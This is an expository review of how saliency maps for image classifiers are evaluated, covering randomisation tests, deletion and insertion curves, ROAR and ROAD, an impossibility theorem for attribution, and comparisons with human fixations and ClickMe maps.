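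Randomising a network's weights changed its gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. A map that clearly outlines a bird can therefore look like a good explanation even if the network can't recognise birds.

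With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were kept, but stayed well above zero when only absolute values were compared. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the lingering bird to the step that multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which comes from the picture alone. Without the multiplication, the map looked random from the third randomised layer on. They recommend comparing maps made with and without this step to see how much of the structure comes from the picture.

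Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, a common index of structural similarity between images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of properly trained networks, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. That map isn't necessarily wrong, because a network that memorises pictures of digits can use only the digits to tell the pictures apart.

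### How the task affects the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) build on this problem to argue more broadly that similar maps from a trained and a random network don't prove that the saliency method ignores the network. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a faithful map of the trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of the random network may do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. ImageNet photographs often have one large object near the centre, which could have a similar effect.

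One test compares saliency maps of a trained network with those of a random network, on tasks where the trained network has to use something the random one wouldn't single out. In the first task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network learned to tell whole digits from cut ones. In the second, a rectangle or a circle accompanied some of the digits, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. In the third, each image joined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the same group of classes. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. For the espresso and baboon, both methods' maps of the trained network concentrated on the espresso, whereas their maps of the random network covered both halves.

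Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But this doesn't explain why only plain gradients changed when Adebayo and colleagues tested both methods, since they used the same task, networks and photographs for both. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, from a few examples. Their broader conclusion is more secure. They argue that passing a randomisation test isn't enough to show which of two methods is better, because a method could pass by producing a different meaningless map for every network.

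### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion test the order in which a map ranks the parts of a picture. If a picture has N patches, the deletion score is

deletion = (1/N) Σ f(x with the k top-ranked patches covered), for k from 1 to N

where f is the probability of the class. The insertion score is the same average as the patches reappear on a blank picture.

Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a picture divided into four patches. The head contributes 0.5, the body 0.3, the grass 0.1 and the sky nothing. One saliency map ranks the patches in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

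| Test and ranking | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Deletion, sky first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, sky first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The first map does better on both tests, with the lower deletion score and the higher insertion score.

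The example assumes that covering a patch only removes what was there. A real classifier was not trained on photographs with grey holes, so its output may fall because the holes differ from its training images. If any grey patch reduced the probability to nearly zero, both maps would get excellent deletion scores.

### Retraining on the damaged pictures

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar damage rather than from missing information.

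Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses this comparison to test maps. It computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch and records their accuracy. A better map should cause a larger drop. On three picture collections, and at every removal level from 10% to 90%, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation caused smaller drops than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

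Many popular methods scored very badly on ROAR, but they may still show what the original network used, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network. If either a wheel or a headlight is enough to recognise a car, a map that correctly highlights the wheel gets a poor score because the new network learns to use the headlight. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which inputs matter for accuracy overall, not for any one prediction.

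Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs carried information about the label. By their definition, the worst possible ranking removes the other twelve first. Removing inputs in that order made accuracy fall quickly unless the model was retrained, in which case accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs. They attributed the early fall to a flaw in the older test, which omits retraining. However, their formula also adds one random disturbance to all 16 inputs, in fixed proportions and about ten times as strong as the signal. The best linear model uses the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The older test was therefore partly right, because the model does use those inputs. A retrained model no longer needs them because it can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative inputs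 with one another.

ROAR also favours maps with large connected regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, which a new network can often infer from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were gone, and smoothing another method's maps raised its score to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting how much each map varies from pixel to pixel.

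### Class information in the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. For example, a network might be trained to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks deletes the object from every picture, but a retrained network can still answer perfectly from the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

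They described this with mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the damaged picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. When all removed pixels have the same colour, a network can infer the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and the mask's information about the class, I(M; C), contributes in full to the left side.

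The masks alone can carry a lot of information about a picture's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks, without any pixel values, and for one attribution method it classified CIFAR-10 pictures with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for their values together.

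To see whether this made the test more reliable, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most salient pixels first and once removing the least salient first. When they filled the removed pixels with one fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling, it was the best in both. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. ROAD therefore leaves out the retraining, which cuts the computing time by about 99%.

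Two tests can agree and both be wrong, because they use the same filling and could share its faults. A blurred patch can still be unlike anything in the training data, and it may leave traces of the object's colour. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking attribution methods across several test settings, which reduces the influence of any one setting but can't remove an error they all share.

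### What changed the ranking in a breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much such choices matter for a vision transformer that sorts breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared several ways of removing a patch. Two fill it with values darker or brighter than anything in the scans, a third uses the darkest value in the scan itself, and attention masking stops the transformer from taking in any information from the patch. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

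| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions, looks useless with black patches but clearly better than random with attention masking. All the scores for black patches are close to 0.333, the class-averaged score a three-class network would get if it gave the same output for every scan. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. The two best methods also switch places, but this is weaker evidence because their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

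The comparison also depends on which part of the curve is scored. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM tied over the whole curve, but over the first 30% of removals, rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117.

The choice of class had a larger effect. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas raw attention gives the same map for every class, so comparing the two favours Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the class-independent methods, while the last layer's attention scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its access to the class. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients, which may have harmed Grad-CAM in other ways.

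Poolpol and colleagues say patch size can also affect the result, as it does for occlusion maps, but they didn't vary it.

The classifier labeled only 57% of the test scans correctly. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter, since a saliency map should be faithful even to an inaccurate network. That follows from the definition of faithfulness, but the same methods might not perform best on a more accurate network.

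### When a method trains on its own test

These weaknesses matter more for AHA, the network that Schinagl and colleagues trained to do well on deletion and insertion. Other methods are not trained on these tests, but AHA's training rewards anything that lowers the deletion score. If blackening some scattered pixels happens to lower the classifier's confidence in the class, a map that ranks those pixels first does well, even if they contain nothing relevant to the class. The blackened image would then be close to an adversarial example.

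Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would let AHA exploit fine artifacts and weaknesses of a particular architecture. AHA therefore ranks whole regions during training and incurs a penalty for isolated peaks. They also report that AHA keeps its advantage on other measures, including ROAD.

A good deletion score for AHA still shows that covering regions in this order, with these fillings, lowers the output quickly. Someone who only wants to find such an order should prefer a method that optimises for it. But the score is weaker evidence that the map shows what the classifier uses on undamaged pictures than the same score from a method that wasn't trained on it. The optional refinement steps weaken this evidence further because they optimise the score on the picture being tested. A fairer test would use a cause that neither the training nor the refinement could take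 into account.

### Planting the cause

Researchers can create such a cause by controlling what a network can learn. Yona and Greenfeld did this by joining pictures so that only one half determined the label.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image, the signal, is in either the top or the bottom block. If the signal is at the bottom, a saliency map should highlight the bottom. The gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the top, because other images in the dataset had their signal there. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs in a simplified setting, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. It also uses leakage to explain differences between the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

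A linear classifier shows how leakage can arise. Let t and u be the strengths of the signal in the top and bottom blocks, and let the logit be t + u. For a picture with its signal at the bottom, (t, u) = (0, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so both blocks get the same score. The gradient correctly reflects that adding a signal to the empty block would raise the logit, but a viewer who takes the map to show where this picture's evidence is will be wrong about the top block. Gradient times input gives (0, 1), which locates the signal correctly here.

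Computer-drawn scenes allow more complicated versions of this test. Yona and Greenfeld cite one by Arras, Osman and Samek that uses CLEVR, a collection of pictures of simple solids. The drawing program records where every object is, but these locations are a fair standard for judging a saliency map only if the network relies on the intended object. A network may learn a shortcut from drawn scenes as easily as from photographs. The test is most convincing if the designers have removed every other cue, or if they verify that the network relies on the object by changing it and recording the network's answers.

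### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew what the map should highlight, but someone examining a new classifier doesn't. People have still used maps to find shortcuts they didn't suspect, such as the copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures. But these published successes don't show how often people look at a map and miss a shortcut, or see one that isn't there.

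Users' opinions of saliency maps aren't enough to establish whether the maps show what the network uses. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study by Wollek and others in which radiologists found attention-based maps useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. A doctor may find a map useful because it highlights the diseased area, whether or not the network used that area. A proper test would show people maps from two networks, only one of which had learned a shortcut, without telling them what the shortcut was, and count both correct detections and false alarms.

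Some shortcuts are also hard to see on any map. A logo can show up as a noticeable bright patch in one corner, but the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray affect every pixel. If a classifier used sharpness, even a perfectly faithful map might highlight the edges of the ribs, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the ribs themselves. Neuhaus and colleagues compiled their catalogue of ImageNet shortcuts by looking at many photographs for each suspected feature rather than at single maps. Seeing bird feeders repeatedly under "hummingbird" is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than one bright patch on one map.

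### Maps that change when the answer doesn't

Small, deliberate changes to a picture can alter its saliency map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite 2019 work by Dombrowski and others, who manipulated explanations with nearly imperceptible changes. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier attacks by two other groups.

A gradient saliency map can change abruptly where the classifier's function has a sharp bend. For example, a classifier might output the larger of two features, f = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01). The output is 1.01 at both points, but the map has moved entirely from x₁ to x₂.

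Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, makes the map more stable. The two gradients become about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) when log(1 + e^(10z))/10 replaces ReLU(z). Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that smoothing a network also lowered the infidelity of its maps, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of small changes to the picture. But if someone smooths the network only to compute the map, the map describes a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

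An unstable map can still be faithful at every point, as the gradient is here. It can mislead people who draw conclusions beyond the image it was computed for. People can also be misled if they trust a map when someone else could have altered the image to hide what the classifier relies on.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what certain maps can reveal about how a model behaves near a given input. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

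- A method is **complete** if the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- A method is **linear** if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

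The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must sometimes take values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, for every behaviour under consideration, the class of possible models must contain a model that behaves that way inside the neighbourhood and is piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition when the behaviours under consideration are themselves piecewise linear.

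Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls, by applying some rule to the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour, and specificity is its worst-case probability of correctly accepting the first. The theorem states that, for every such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

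The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at brightness 0 to 0.6 at brightness 0.4, then falls as 1 − x. Both output 0.5 for this pixel and 0 for the baseline. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the difference between these outputs, which is 0.5 for both models. But raising the brightness to 0.55 raises the first model's output to 0.55 and lowers the second's to 0.45.

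For models with many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them. Linearity reduces that feature's score to the one-feature case, and completeness then determines it. One can give the feature any score by changing the function outside the neighbourhood, without changing how the model behaves inside it.

The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee that increasing a feature with a positive score would increase the output, or that the output is insensitive to a feature with a score of zero. Such inferences can still be correct in particular cases. The scores are informative for linear models, and knowledge that excludes the models for which they mislead could make them informative elsewhere. Integrated Gradients still correctly divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, within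 a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient can reliably distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but the bad cases might not arise in trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used the scores to predict the effect of small changes to single features. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, were also close to guessing on the three image data sets. The image results concern individual pixels, which rarely matter much alone, so they are weaker evidence about whether a map can identify an important region. The researchers do, however, extend the theorem to groups of features.

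Running the model repeatedly avoids the theorem because the user sees the outputs near the input directly, and not a single score that also depends on a distant baseline. This still requires some limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise a narrow spike could hide between any two queries. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit change in a feature. If it reaches ε somewhere within a range δ, it must differ from zero over a whole stretch around that point. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries can then detect this with

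sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and no false alarms. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that may change together, the chance per query is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed for a sensitivity above 90%. Searching a whole photograph this way is impractical, but testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer queries. Someone who thinks a classifier relies on a watermark can edit the watermark in many pictures and record the classifier's outputs, though the edits must look natural for the same reason as in deletion tests.

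## Where people look and what models use

Saliency maps originally marked what stands out in a picture, and researchers used them to predict where people would look. Researchers have since collected maps of the parts people consider important for recognising an object, and compared them with saliency maps computed for classifiers. A mismatch may mean that the classifier uses the wrong features, but it can have other causes.

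### The Itti-Koch model

Itti, Koch and Niebur introduced the best-known early model of visual saliency in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998). The model doesn't recognise objects, and they set its filters by hand.

The model first makes nine pictures, numbered 0 to 8. Picture 0 is the original, and each later picture is half as wide and half as high as the one before. A single value in picture c therefore summarises an area of the original about 2ᶜ pixels wide. At each scale, the model measures brightness, two colour differences (red against green and blue against yellow) and, using Gabor filters, the strength of edges in four orientations.

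Next, it looks for places that differ from their surroundings. For each measurement F, it subtracts a coarse scale from a fine one:

contrast = |F(c) − F(s)|, with c = 2, 3 or 4 and s = c + 3 or c + 4

F(c) is the centre and F(s) is the surround. If red minus green is +1 on a lone red berry and −1 on the leaves of the green hedge around it, the contrast is about 2 at the berry and 0 deep in the hedge. In the paper, the colour formula has the surround's sign reversed, which would give 0 for the berry and contradict the paper's description. Seven measurements, each taken at six pairs of scales, make 42 maps.

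Adding these maps directly would make the berry hard to pick out, because the leaves' many edges fill the orientation maps with peaks. Normalisation therefore gives more weight to maps with one outstanding peak. It rescales each map so that its highest peak is M, finds the average m of all the other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)². With M = 10, a colour map whose other peaks average 1 is multiplied by 81, and an orientation map whose other peaks average 9 is multiplied by 1.

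Finally, the model adds up the maps within each of the three channels, normalises the sums (N) and averages them:

saliency = [ N(brightness) + N(colour) + N(orientation) ] / 3

The model selects the highest point first. It then suppresses that location for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time so that it can select the next highest point.

Like people, the model immediately found an item with a unique colour or orientation, no matter how many other items surrounded it. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search took longer as the number of bars grew. For photographs, Itti and colleagues compared the locations the model selected with a measure of fine detail, and cautioned that the result didn't necessarily indicate a similarity to human eye movements.

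### Predicting fixations from object features

Fixations are the points where the gaze rests between jumps, and an eye tracker can record them. To score a prediction, researchers turn the model's map into a probability for each position, then check how much probability it gave to the places where people looked. People tend to look near the centre of any picture, so the usual baseline is a map of that tendency alone. The score is called information gain:

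IG = (1/N) Σ [ log₂ p(xᵢ) − log₂ p₀(xᵢ) ], summed over N fixations

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the position of fixation i, and p₀(xᵢ) is the probability that the baseline assigns to it. Suppose the baseline gives two fixated positions a probability of 0.01 each, and the model gives them 0.04 and 0.005. The gains are 2 bits and −1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits per fixation.

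People look at faces and text far more than at wallpaper, but local contrast can't distinguish a face from a patch of wallpaper with the same contrast. A network could learn this preference from fixations, but eye-tracking datasets are small. Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge (2014), in *Deep Gaze I*, therefore reused AlexNet, which had already learned to recognise objects.

Its successor, *DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016), uses the classifier VGG-19 with its weights unchanged. A small second network turns VGG's activations at each position into a score. The model then blurs the scores, adds a bias toward the image centre and applies a softmax over all positions. Because the second network handles one position at a time, it can't assemble a face detector from simpler parts, so VGG must already encode most of the information used in the prediction. As with a linear probe, this doesn't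 show that VGG uses the same features to classify objects.

The researchers estimated the highest possible information gain by predicting each person's fixations from everyone else's. On 463 photographs, DeepGaze II reached 87% of that estimate, compared with 56% for DeepGaze I and 34% for eDN, an earlier network trained directly on fixations. The change from AlexNet to VGG brought the largest single improvement from DeepGaze I to DeepGaze II. In the published examples, DeepGaze II was better at finding text, faces and people, but it still missed a faint logo on a bakery window that people had looked at.

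The newest saliency models use CLIP and DINOv2. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) reports 1.25 bits per fixation on the standard benchmark, compared with 1.07 for the previous best model. But fixations also depend on how an experiment was run. A model trained on one eye-tracking dataset and tested on another lost more than 40% of its information gain, and training on four other datasets still left 58% of that loss. Adjusting fewer than 20 parameters to the new dataset, such as the strength of the centre bias and the amount of blur, recovered 76% of the remaining loss.

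On one benchmark, a model that predicts where people look scored 1.07 bits, above the supposed limit of 0.87. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) traces such results to the way researchers estimate the limit. The usual method blurs every recorded fixation by the same amount, and a typical dataset has only about 15 viewers per picture. A more flexible estimate raised the limit by 5% to 15% for the median picture, depending on the dataset. However, that estimate also uses a leading model's predictions, so it is no longer based only on human data.

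### Asking people which parts matter

Most eye-tracking datasets record people looking at pictures with nothing in particular to recognise. *Clicktionary*, a game described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), instead had one player reveal parts of a picture while another tried to name the object from those parts. Because the game needed pairs of players, it was limited to a few hundred pictures.

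Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, replaced the second player with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its category name and paints over the parts that seem most informative. The network receives only those parts. The round ends when the network recognises the object or after seven seconds, and faster recognition earns more points. The 1,235 players painted 472,946 maps across 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

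ClickMe players might have learned to mark what helps the network rather than what helps people, but this is less likely because their maps correlated strongly with those from the all-human game. The researchers also flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each one showed an animal. When regions were revealed in order of their ClickMe ranking, people reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. When the ranking instead came from where people had moved a mouse while freely viewing the pictures, they needed the whole picture. The ClickMe regions are enough for people to tell animals from other things, but the experiment doesn't show that people need those regions, or that the regions are enough to tell one species from another.

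### Agreement with people as accuracy rose

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared ClickMe maps with the plain gradient maps of 84 networks. For each picture, they calculated the rank correlation between the human and network maps. They then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

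The highest score was 38%, for DenseNet121, which corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks did no better than a control that used the average ClickMe map for every picture, which reflects little more than the tendency of objects to be near the centre.

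Saturation could be partly responsible, since it can lower the gradient at the parts people mark even if the better networks still use them. A second experiment avoided this problem by not using attribution. People and networks had to detect animals in pictures that showed varying amounts of the regions marked in Clicktionary, surrounded by noise. The more accurate networks again resembled people less in how their accuracy rose as more of the object became visible. Some of this difference may come from how well each network classifies noisy pictures, which are unlike its training photographs.

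Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal with newer networks and smoothed gradients. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, accounting for about half of their variation, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The ResNet-50's close match is unsurprising, since adversarial training favours features that people can see.

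They also describe a similar pattern in how well networks predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Prediction improved until ImageNet accuracy reached about 70%, then got worse. This comparison doesn't use saliency maps, so faulty attribution can't explain the pattern. But the comparison measures what networks encode, and two networks that encode the same features may still rely on different ones to classify images.

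### Training networks to match people

Networks can learn to emphasize the same parts of an image as people if the training objective rewards it. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a module that strengthens or weakens activations at each position, and trained the module to match people's ClickMe maps while the network learned to name objects. When they trained only on pictures from the ClickMe collection, matching the maps lowered the error rate from 53.9% to 49.3%. Training the module on plain boxes around the objects worked less well, so the detail in the human maps helped.

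Fel and colleagues trained the gradient map itself. Apart from a penalty on large weights, their loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ ‖ z(Pₖ(g))⁺ − z(Pₖ(h))⁺ ‖, summed over scales k

where g is the network's gradient map and h is the human map. Pₖ shrinks a map to scale k, much as the Itti-Koch model shrinks a picture, and z rescales it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only the regions with above-average scores count. For pictures without a human map, the loss uses the labels alone.

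This raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people rose greatly, but its accuracy hardly improved.

The higher agreement is weak evidence that these networks now use the parts people mark, because the loss rewards agreement directly. Training can reshape a network's gradient map without changing its answer much, since a function can have many different slopes at a point and still take the same value there. The trained networks, especially the transformer, also became more like people in the animal experiment, which is stronger evidence because that experiment wasn't part of the loss. Even that test isn't fully independent, since it revealed regions that people had marked, and the networks had learned from very similar markings. Linsley, Feng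 and Serre add that networks trained this way predict the responses of monkey neurons better and respond to adversarial attacks more as people do.

Agreement can also change without any human maps in training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* kept the architecture and training pictures the same and varied the weights of two aims in the loss, naming the class and estimating how probable the picture is. Agreement with ClickMe was highest when naming the class had a weight of 0.7 and estimating the picture's probability had a weight of 0.3, and lower when either aim was used alone. The training objective can therefore affect agreement by itself, although the ImageNet experiment used one architecture and pictures that another network had compressed first.

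### What a mismatch can mean

Where people look doesn't always show what information they use. Someone who sees the photograph of the cow on the beach may look at the cow's face, although the animal's outline would have been enough to recognise it, and may notice the sand without looking straight at it. A classifier's map that highlights the outline would differ from that person's fixations, but the difference wouldn't mean the classifier had made a mistake.

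ClickMe comes closer to measuring use, but it records what people think is informative when they already know the answer. Players nearly always marked the faces of animals, even of snakes. For ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, the face may not be the best evidence of breed. A player who can't tell two terriers apart can still mark the face, because the breed's name is on the screen. If the coat distinguishes the breeds better, a network that relies on it will be more accurate even though it agrees less with people. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that such unfamiliar strategies may be highly valuable in biomedical images.

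Recent networks may disagree with people because they have surpassed them on ImageNet or because they exploit flaws in the dataset as shortcuts. Fel and colleagues considered these explanations equally likely. Agreement scores can't settle the question, since both explanations predict low scores.

A high score can mislead too, because guided backpropagation's outlines might match people's maps well even for a network with random weights. Even a faithful map that highlights a dog's face doesn't show whether the network responds to the arrangement of the eyes and nose or to the texture of the fur.

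A human map is more useful for choosing what to test. A network's map might highlight a dog's coat where people marked only the face. Recolouring the coat in many pictures would show whether the network relies on the coat's colour. Photographs of the same breeds from another source would show whether that colour still predicts the label.
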